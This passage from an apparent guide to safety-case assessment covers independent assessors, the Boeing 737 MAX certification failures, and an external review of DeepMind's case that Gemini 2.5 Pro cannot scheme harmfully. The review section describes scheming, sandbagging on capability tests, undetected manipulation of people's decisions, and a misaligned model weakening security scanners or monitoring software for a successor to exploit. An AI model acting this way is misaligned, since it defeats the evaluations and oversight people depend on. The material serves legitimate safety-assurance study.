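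6. **Say what a good argument contains, in terms that an auditor can find on the page.** The usual fault here is the adjective. A criterion that asks for "sufficient" evidence or a "robust" argument hands the whole question back to the assessor, while one that asks for two arguments with no shared test data settles part of it in advance.

7. **Fix the procedure for changing the criteria.** It should name who approves a change and require published reasons. A review already under way should continue under the version in force when it began, except where the change makes the criteria stricter.

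## Choosing independent assessors and planning the review

Once the acceptance criteria exist, someone must judge whether a safety case meets them. A duty-holder or its customer can hire an independent safety assessor (ISA), a person or team outside the project who examines whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system satisfies them. The assessor reports a judgement, and someone else usually decides whether to approve.

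Four British professional societies for engineers, computing specialists and safety practitioners run the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group, which advises on independent safety assessment. Its main documents are the *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) and three sets of guidance. They record what experienced practitioners consider good practice, but cite no study of whether assessors who follow the advice catch more errors.

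### Showing that an assessor is competent

Assessors who follow the code must be "demonstrably competent", so a good reputation is not enough. The Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) divides competence into technical skill, knowledge of the system and its regulations, and behaviour, which includes noticing when one is becoming less independent. It also describes three levels of competence: supervised practitioners, who need oversight; practitioners, who can work alone; and experts, who can work on novel systems because they know why people do things the way they do and how systems have failed in the past.

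A buyer can check an assessor's claims against past projects, training records, qualifications, published papers and committee work. None of this shows whether the assessor's earlier verdicts were right, which is what the buyer would most like to know.

The buyer also needs some expertise. The Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) advises that whoever judges an assessor's competence should be competent to do so, which raises the question of how to establish that person's competence. Some industries deal with this through accreditation, in which a specialist body vets assessors on behalf of all buyers. In Canada, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC, 2024) runs such a programme for railway assessors, based on an international standard for inspection bodies.

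Few assessors know everything a review needs, so the plan has to list the gaps and who will fill them. It should also cover foreseeable absences, such as a retirement halfway through. Planners need to know the limits of their own knowledge to identify the gaps, and the Working Group advises anyone who can't recognise those limits not to write the plan.

### Kinds of independence

The code distinguishes between an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation, and more critical systems usually need more separation. A colleague who did not work on the design can catch the designers' mistakes, but may report to the same manager, who has a deadline to meet. An assessor in another department has a different manager but the same employer. An assessor from another company has a different manager and a different employer, but may still hope for the client's next contract.

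Money can therefore compromise an assessor who is independent on the organisation chart. The Working Group rules out making payment conditional on the client accepting the conclusions. A fixed fee is better, but the assessor may still hope for repeat business. The same problem arises when AI developers choose and pay their own auditors.

Intellectual independence is harder to see. An assessor who recommended a design will be judging their own idea at review. Under the code, assessors may therefore give general advice, such as how to interpret a standard, but may not tell a project which design option to take or how to deal with a specific hazard. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because assessors may explain the consequences of a technology choice, and an alert project team can usually work out which choice they prefer. Assessors can also lack intellectual independence without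 any conflict of interest if they trained alongside the designers and learned to worry about the same things.

An assessor from outside the project knows less about the system and depends on what the project team hands over, so the contract should guarantee access to documents and test results, including those held by suppliers. Assessors should also justify their independence in writing at the start and report any conflict of interest that arises later.

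### Putting a panel together

A complex system usually needs a team of assessors, with one lead assessor responsible for the whole review. Some members should be specialists in the technology and in how people will use it. Others should be experts in method, who know how hazard analyses and statistical arguments go wrong in any industry. For example, a brake engineer may notice that the testers used the wrong brake pads, while a statistician may notice that 5,000 successful tests are far too few to support a claim of one failure in a million demands.

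A panel can also appoint someone to oppose the case, although the Working Group's documents do not provide for this role. Assessors who read a safety case from start to finish tend to ask whether each step is plausible. An opponent can start from an accident and work backwards, looking for a way it could happen that the case does not rule out. Colleagues may discount the objections because raising them is the opponent's job. It helps to give the role to a specialist, with time set aside for it, and to require a written answer to each serious objection before the group discussion begins.

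The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) came from a panel with several of these features. The FAA set up the panel after two crashes to examine the agency's own approval of the aircraft. A former head of the US accident investigation board chaired it, and its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The FAA's representatives had not worked on the original approval. Members could make recommendations without reaching a consensus, so a lone dissenter could still be heard.

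### Raising concerns and protecting time

Disagreements are easier to handle if the plan provides for them. The Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) recommends deciding in advance how the assessor will document formal messages about safety, and who the assessor can approach above the usual contact. The client may comment on a draft report but may not veto it or insist on changes. If the client rejects the assessor's judgement, the code obliges the assessor to try to inform the people responsible for the system's safety, which may mean going to the regulator. The contract should protect an assessor who does this from any penalty.

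The code also advises against subjective findings, because an assessor cannot defend them. This discourages complaints about matters of taste. Elsewhere the code recommends separating evidence from opinion, so an assessor can still record a concern they cannot yet explain, labelled as an opinion.

Assessors should avoid delaying the project where they can, but not by doing an inadequate review. They often have little time, and may report a problem when the developer has little time left to act on it. Reading early drafts helps, but the verdict applies only to the final version, so an assessor who approved of a draft still has to find out what changed afterwards.

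### Deciding how hard to look

The Working Group's principle is that rigour should be proportionate to risk. In the planning guidance, this risk depends on the worst harm the system could do and how likely the safety case is to contain an error that matters, never on the risk stated in the case itself. An assessor who skims a case because the stated risk is very low may miss the mistake that made it look low.

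A rough calculation shows why the claimed figure should count for little before the review. Suppose the developer claims that the chance of a fatal accident is one in 10 million a year. The assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the case contains a serious error, and that the true figure would then be one in 100. The overall chance is about 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000 a year, 5,000 times the claimed figure. Lowering the claim to one in a billion would barely change the overall chance.

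Novel technology, complexity and a developer's record of weak safety cases make an error more likely. So do reused components, because the new team may not fully understand how they behave. Beginners make mistakes through unfamiliarity, and veterans through complacency. The Working Group offers no formula for combining these factors, so choosing the level of rigour also requires expert judgement.

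Rigour has two dimensions besides the choice of method. Coverage is how many strands of the argument the assessor examines, and depth is how far the assessor follows each one towards the original evidence. For example, the safety case for a driverless airport shuttle might claim the same very low risk for the brakes and the cabin heating. A brake failure could kill dozens of people, while the heater, as described, could at worst cause a minor burn. The assessor might plan the work as follows.

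| | Brakes | Cabin heating |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All 40 hazards and every protection against them | The three worst hazards |
| Depth | Down to the original test records | The main argument and a summary of the evidence |
| Calculations | Repeat them by a different method | Check that the answers are plausible |
| Tests | Check the conditions, the conduct and the results | Check that the results are plausible |

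Reviewing the brakes requires both coverage and depth, because they catch different errors. An assessor who checked all 40 braking hazards against the main argument alone could find one with no protection, but would not discover that the engineers had tested the brakes only in dry weather. The assessor could discover that by following only three hazards down to the test records, but might then miss an unprotected hazard among the other 37. If the safety case only summarises the brake tests, the assessor should report this as a weakness and not settle for a shallower review.

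The plan also has to allow for unexpected findings. If the assessor learns that the heater runs on a large lithium battery under the seats, the worst accident the heating could cause becomes a fire in a full cabin, and the heating needs the same scrutiny as the brakes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, false sensor readings caused a software function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reconstructs how the FAA came to approve the aircraft.

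The FAA formally authorises certain current Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, an example of the reliance on manufacturers' engineers that Downer described. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had kept two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated final approval of one in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017.

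By then MCAS had changed. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original design worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It still took its reading from a single sensor at a time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the new low-speed role.

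On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew's manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

According to AIN's (2020) summary of an inspector general's report, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS but key certification engineers did not. Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says it told regulators about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The House committee's staff accept that some of Boeing's communications covered the new range. Boeing's account is compatible with a serious failure of review, because the information did not reach everyone who needed it to judge the aircraft's safety.

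Boeing had also influenced how closely the FAA looked. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*, reported the inspector general's finding that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not flag MCAS, so the agency did not concentrate on it. The depth of the review therefore depended on the applicant's own account of the risk, which the Working Group's rule is meant to prevent.

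An assessor following that rule would have asked what MCAS could do at full strength if its sensor failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have required a separate paper on it. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. Reviewers who know how an aircraft crashed can easily overestimate what they would have spotted beforehand, but some people did ask the right question at the time. In December 2015 one of Boeing's delegated engineers asked by email whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction. The following June, an adviser to the delegated engineers asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down.

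Boeing also had more direct evidence of danger. In a simulator test in 2012, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of the four delegated engineers who knew of it told the FAA. These engineers knew more than most outsiders could have learned, but the FAA could use that knowledge only if they passed it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegated staff, 39 per cent of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

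A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also found that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review identified another gap, which was that Boeing did not have to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft. Because the MAX was a modified 737, Boeing only had to show that the changed and affected parts met the rules.

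Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to use two sensors. The FAA appointed an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign, and the team produced the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). A 2020 law lets the agency impose larger fines on manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegated staff, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Larger fines may deter managers from pressuring delegated engineers, but those engineers still work for the manufacturer. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. The official record still lists two as open, one on the rule for modified aircraft and one on the procedures of the FAA group whose official let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual.

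### Signs of a weak panel

Several signs suggest that a panel is not independent:

- A member's fee, promotion or next contract depends on someone who wants the system approved.
- A member proposed part of the design, or one of the protections, that the panel is now judging.
- The client can rewrite the report or delay it until the decision no longer depends on it.
- Members don't know whom to approach with a serious concern, or expect to suffer for raising one.
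- The developer influences a test that is supposed to check its claims. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing did this after the crashes, when the FAA used a simulator to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Others suggest that it is not competent:

- No member can explain, without the developer's help, the worst thing the system could do or what has changed since the last draft.
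- The members' experience leaves out an important technology or the people who will operate the system, and the plan names nobody to fill the gap.
- There are too few specialists for the work. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding that the FAA had assigned "an inadequate number" of them to the MAX.
- The panel reviews a subsystem lightly because the safety case describes it as low-risk or as a minor change.
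- The findings are all about missing signatures and inconsistent formatting, and none is about how the system could hurt someone.

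## Reviewing the argument and its evidence

An assessor with criteria and a plan still has to read the safety case and decide whether its evidence supports its conclusion. One of the more developed methods for doing this is Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield, a safety-case specialist at City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. Their 2020 paper, *Assurance 2.0*, treats a safety case as a tree, with one claim about the whole system at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The assessor looks for flaws in the tree rather than rebuilding it. A case passes if it is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Some doubts can remain if people have examined them and chosen to accept them.

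There is little evidence yet on how well Assurance 2.0 works. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studied 19 practitioners, of whom at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence in a case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) now gives a detailed public example of its use, applying it to an argument that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Their contact with DeepMind was limited. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Because the method's inventor, Bloomfield, worked on this review, other teams might get less from the method.

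### DeepMind's argument

An AI system schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good goals. It argued that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming even if its goals were bad. The argument has two branches, which lead to the conclusion as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth, meaning the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled people can, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
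2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm.

DeepMind supported the first branch with published research and a comparison with human employees. It argued that companies' oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to commit sabotage. DeepMind supported the second branch with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

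The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 also gives the argument some redundancy, because if a model needs both abilities to do severe harm, DeepMind can be wrong about one of them and the conclusion still holds. If either ability is enough by itself, the redundancy disappears and DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both. The reviewers praised the case for setting out its structure and some of its weaknesses more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model. This openness made a detailed review possible.

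### Fixing the decision and the definitions

A reviewer needs to know what decision the case supports, because that determines how much to demand of it. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the case they reviewed had supported a real deployment decision or was only a piece of research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short document describing the model, cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework, published later, calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, and a gap that ought to stop a deployment may be ordinary in a research paper.

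The reviewers then looked for four definitions. The first problem was that the case does not define "severe harm", and DeepMind has said elsewhere that the exact threshold is for society to decide. They needed a threshold to continue, so they wrote their own, drawing on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale. They counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

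The boundaries of the system were also unclear. A deployed AI model usually has instructions, stored memory, software tools, access controls, monitors, and people who assign and approve its work. The reviewers modelled such a system as eleven components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. Other components can supply what the language model lacks. For example, a model that can't work out where it is running may find this in its instructions.

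DeepMind described the environment as "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. DeepMind also defined the period of validity informally. It expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. The reviewers thought this especially risky because the case relies on the model lacking planning, creativity and awareness of context, and the developer is working to build these abilities because they make a product more useful.

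Finally, they compared the main claim with the argument beneath it. In DeepMind's diagram, the main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's abstract has the weaker "almost certainly incapable", and its text is mostly about harm through scheming. The diagram's claim also covers harm from a misaligned model that hides nothing, but the argument barely discusses that case.

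### Looking for hazards independently

Reviewers who start from the duty-holder's list of hazards are likely to check the items on it and miss what it leaves out. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers do their own hazard analysis first, working individually before they compare notes. The team had already read DeepMind's paper, including its three threats (sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions), so their own analysis was less independent than they recommend.

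They still found routes to harm that DeepMind's argument does not cover. Some of these depend on a later model. A misaligned model that helps write security software could add a rule that makes a scanner skip certain files, and a more capable successor could exploit the gap months later. Even a well-behaved model could contribute to a disaster if staff relied on it so heavily that they no longer understood the systems it maintained.

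Other routes begin with a mistake by an employee. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The change passes the automatic checks and a reviewer approves it, but it then sets off failures across Google Cloud under normal variation in demand, taking down payment processors and hospitals. The reviewers rated stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary for the model in this scenario.

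DeepMind could fairly answer that accidents of this kind were never part of a case about scheming, but that answer works only if the company narrows its main claim, as the reviewers recommended. The reviewers also used the analysis to decide how rigorous the case should be. They put it in the most demanding class because the possible harm was severe, many people might be exposed to it, and covert behaviour is inherently hard to control.

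### Testing each inference

In Assurance 2.0, the lower claims in each step of an argument should together guarantee the claim they support. Suppose a developer argues that a machine is safe because engineers have controlled all twelve hazards on a list. The conclusion follows only if the list is complete and no two of the hazards combine into something worse. The developer has to state that condition as a "side-claim" and support it like any other claim. The method also restricts developers to five kinds of step. They can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, split a claim into parts, calculate a result, or attach evidence.

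Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate two questions about such an argument. It is valid if its pieces connect properly, which software can check. It is sound if its premises are also true, which people have to judge by reading the justification for each step. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the result only resembles a proof, because its premises are plausible rather than certain. A developer can also make any step valid by adding a side-claim that nobody can support, but the doubt is then stated in the argument, where an assessor can find it.

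DeepMind's argument had no side-claims and attached test results directly to claims, with no explanation of why the results supported them. For example, the argument included nothing to show why the stealth tests supported the claim that they reflect the stealth needed for real scheming.

The reviewers' most important finding concerned premise 1, which relies on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They developed two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the usual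 controls were enough to cause the harm, without exceptional stealth.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike failure meets it. Both incidents were accidents. They show that a very damaging change can pass ordinary controls when nobody is hiding it, which suggests that a saboteur might not have to hide much. One such case is enough to refute a general claim about human oversight, but not to show that Google's controls would fail. DeepMind had not described those controls in enough detail for anyone to judge whether they would.

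The reviewers also checked the citations. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. For the need for situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus and two sources. One of those sources also discusses ways AI can go wrong without situational awareness.

### Finding and recording defeaters

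A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence for a claim is inadequate. The CrowdStrike failure rebuts DeepMind's claim about human oversight. The complaint that the stealth tests were too narrow undercuts the claim that the model lacks stealth, but it isn't evidence that the model is stealthy.

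An assessor can begin with no more than a feeling that something is wrong with a step. Assurance 2.0 allows the assessor to mark the step with that doubt, and someone then has to dismiss it or turn it into a specific defeater and investigate. The investigation can end in three ways:

- **The defeater is wrong.** The assessor records why and keeps the record for later readers who have the same worry.
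- **The defeater is right and it matters.** The developer has to change the argument, and perhaps the system.
- **The defeater is right but the flaw is insignificant.** The developer can accept it openly as a residual doubt.

Until one of these happens, the claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) presents this as a defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes.

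Two members of the DeepMind review team searched for defeaters, taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. Their published list has 20 entries, ten of which DeepMind had already noted but not resolved. For instance, DeepMind had pointed out that an AI may act too fast for people to oversee, that the company's own human comparison groups were small, and that a model might deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

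A long list of defeaters can also mislead, because a developer can fill it with weak objections that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for raising or dismissing each defeater, the assumptions behind that reasoning, and how much damage the defeater would do if it were right. A later reviewer can check the dismissals and reopen any whose assumptions no longer hold.

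### Common fallacies

Assessors can start from a published list of fallacies when they review an argument. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers independently read three real safety arguments and mark any faulty reasoning. The reviewers found 29 fallacies in nine pages of a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, 14 in two pages of a preliminary study on managing European airspace as a whole, and only two in a 22-page case for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

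The most common fault in the first case was evidence that was not relevant to the claim. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four supporting statements were only that somebody had specified some part of the training. In the airspace study, the argument for the safety of the whole airspace relied on the safety of each region and left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to another.

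Greenwell and colleagues then took the fallacies from five general lists, removed those unlikely to appear in a safety case, such as emotional appeals, and sorted the remaining 33 into eight groups.

| Group | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The claim reappears among its own premises, or a definition makes it trivially true |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material that hides a weakly supported claim |
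| Fallacious appeals | An irrelevant authority or common practice in place of evidence |
| Mathematical fallacies | A sample that is too small or unrepresentative, or a figure that is too precise |
| Unsupported assertions | No evidence for the claim, or only a lack of evidence against it |
| Anecdotal arguments | Proof that the claim holds in some circumstances but not in general |
| Omission of key evidence | No account of how safe parts interact, or of known counter-evidence |
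| Linguistic fallacies | A vague word, or one whose meaning shifts during the argument |

The second branch of DeepMind's argument may commit the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, because it concludes that an ability is absent because it was not observed. Greenwell and colleagues do not count this as a fallacy if the search was thorough enough, so the reviewer needs to judge how thoroughly DeepMind searched.

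A list like this does not guarantee that reviewers will agree. The tallies suggest that the two reviewers had only 8 of the 45 fallacies in common. This is partly because one of them stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring in the first case, but without that category they still had only 4 of the other 29 in common. They worked before the taxonomy existed, and the authors had planned trials to test whether it would help but had not yet run them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) offers a more recent classification, of defeaters instead of fallacies.

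### Weighing the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby split every use of evidence into a "measured" claim, about what the evidence is, and a "useful" claim, about what it means. They illustrate the difference with American bombers in the Second World War. Planes came back with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11). Because the count included only planes that had survived, it showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. The armour therefore belonged on the engines, although the count had seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage.

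To judge how well evidence supports a useful claim, an assessor asks whether it would be more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, expressed this as

weight = log [ *P*(evidence if the claim is true) / *P*(evidence if the claim is false) ]

Evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a weight of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without stealth would fail DeepMind's tests 95 per cent of the time. If a stealthy model would fail only 5 per cent of the time, a failure is 19 times as likely from a model without stealth, so it is strong evidence that the model lacks stealth. If a stealthy model would fail half the time, because the tests miss its kind of stealth or because it is sandbagging, the ratio falls to 1.9.

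Barrett and colleagues asked the same question but answered in words, on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They declined to report point likelihoods in their main findings because they considered such figures highly subjective, and because the tests overlapped, so nobody could combine the results as if they were independent. The main disagreement was also about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. In the invented example, that disagreement amounts to whether the second figure should be 5 or 50 per cent, and writing down a number would not settle it. Bloomfield and Rushby had themselves advised against numerical values in most cases.

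| Claim | Confirmation |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

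The reviewers reached these ratings by looking at what each test required. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were versions of one problem, in which the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly, even if it understood its situation well. Only two of the five stealth tests provided much support for DeepMind's claim. In one the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitor. The reviewers thought two of the others counted weakly against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

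The ratings are the opinions of the two people who did this part of the work, and another pair might have chosen different words. The two found it useful that the exercise made them look at the evidence from several angles, but the team concluded that the ratings themselves "were not directly useful". The team suggests that other reviewers try the exercise if they have time.

### Building counter-cases

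A counter-case is an argument against the safety case's conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write it, since people with a different viewpoint may think of objections that nobody reading the original would. The DeepMind reviewers brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising. All three are arguments that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, not that it would.

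The first counter-case is that the tests cannot support the conclusion. The reviewers objected that the tests were narrow and that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. It would be circular to reply that a model without situational awareness would not know when to sandbag, because the tests are the evidence that the model lacks situational awareness. The reviewers also argued that behavioural tests can never provide the assurance needed when a failure could be catastrophic, for which they mention failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹. This objection applies equally to any AI safety case that relies on behavioural tests, so it does not help to tell a good one from a bad one.

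The second is that DeepMind relied too much on human oversight. It did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut the model down. The comparison with employees is also doubtful, because an AI can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of one model may share a flaw. Reviewers get tired, and they become less careful as they come to trust a system. If AI also helps to write the software that monitors AI, a misaligned model could attack the oversight itself.

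The third is that DeepMind offered evidence about the product but none about the organisation. The case did not show how the company would control changes to the model after testing, or how it would stop a model with access to the testing software from tampering with it. Nor did it show who could overrule commercial pressure, or whether the people running the tests were competent.

A counter-case is easier to build than a safety case because it needs only one good objection. A team that tries to build one will nearly always find something to object to, so its objections are most informative after the developer has had a chance to answer them. This review stopped after one round, and the reviewers recommend more exchanges between the two sides.

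### Judging what doubt remains

By the end of a review, every defeater should be refuted or knowingly accepted. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want developers to eliminate all but negligible risks. Barrett and colleagues add that reviewers may want to estimate the remaining risk before they read the developer's estimate, to avoid anchoring on it.

DeepMind had called its own defeaters important but said the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean it had accepted the risks, and objected that it had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. In some cases the company could remove a defeater by narrowing the claim. For example, it had noted that commercial pressure might lead a developer to weaken its oversight. The reviewers suggested limiting the case to a deployment with specified oversight, so that it would no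 longer apply if the company dropped those measures. Because so many defeaters were still open, the reviewers did not assess how much confidence the case deserved.

### Written checks and judgement in the DeepMind review

Many of the findings came from comparing the case with written guidance on structuring safety cases, or with the documents that established safety-critical industries expect. They include the undefined terms, the mismatch between the diagram and the text, the missing side-claims, the unexplained evidence and the unresolved defeaters. The case also lacked a hazard log, a risk-reduction target and an estimate of the remaining risk. A careful reader with a checklist could have found nearly all of these problems without knowing much about AI.

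The reviewers needed judgement to see that a software accident in 2024 is relevant to what a scheming AI could do, that nine differently worded tests are really the same test, and that the deployment belonged in the most demanding class. Rating the evidence also required judgement.

DeepMind could correct many of the faults in the first group by rewriting the document, without running another test or changing the model. The rewritten case would pass the checklist, but the evidence that the model lacked stealth would be as weak as before. An approval process that used only the checklist would approve it.

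The checks are still a good place to start because they take little effort. On a first reading, before the structured work began, the team could already see that the case was incomplete, and members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of the problems. If they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back then and asked for the missing material. They also kept their first impressions, reread them at the end, and found points that the structured review had not developed. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although a model might be able to do it partly or sometimes.

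### Do AI safety cases leave out too much?

Some safety engineers think that the faults in DeepMind's case are common in the field. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise "alignment safety cases", their term for those that AI developers and alignment researchers have proposed for advanced models. Those who propose them often justify the approach by pointing to its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is no reason to trust a safety case for AI if it leaves out the techniques that those industries rely on.

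Their main complaint is that most of these cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they passed test flights. A proper case would also cover choices about training data and methods, and monitoring until the model is retired.

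Feakins and colleagues also object that many of these cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a badly specified goal then becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches the threshold, and who decides. They found the same gap between evidence and claim that Barrett and colleagues found in DeepMind's case. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

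Defenders of alignment safety cases can answer that the older methods depend on conditions that AI does not meet. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can work out in advance how its parts might fail. Developers do not specify most of a large AI model's abilities but discover them after training, often by testing, so a perfect record of their design decisions would not reveal whether the model could help to make a weapon. The argument therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished product than it does in aviation. Defenders can also say that a developer has to decide whether to release a particular model, and that a case limited to that decision and the worst harms is more useful than an unfinished one about everything.

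Feakins and colleagues accept part of this. They doubt that many quantitative methods will transfer to advanced AI, expect mathematical proof to be difficult for such complex systems, and think that the tests AI researchers have developed could form an important part of a safety case. Their example covers deception and help with weapons of mass destruction, and its evidence comes from published research on various systems. It therefore shows how they would lay out a case, but not that one would succeed for a real model.

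The defenders' answer is a good reason not to demand a complete list of failures before training begins. It does not justify omitting an explanation of why a test result supports a claim, since writing one requires no knowledge of how the model works inside. If developers keep discovering new abilities after release, a case based on one round of tests will go out of date sooner than a case for an aircraft, which strengthens the argument for updating the case throughout the model's life. Lee and colleagues themselves keep the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and propose updating the case as new test results and monitoring data come in.

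## Eliciting and combining expert probabilities

Sometimes a developer needs a probability that nobody can measure. An engineer who draws a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures could combine into an accident, must assign a probability to every branch, but a new component has no service record to base it on. Developers usually turn to elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining probabilities or estimates from experts. Elicitation can remove some known errors and leaves a record that others can check, but it cannot give experts knowledge they lack.

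### Questions that experts can answer

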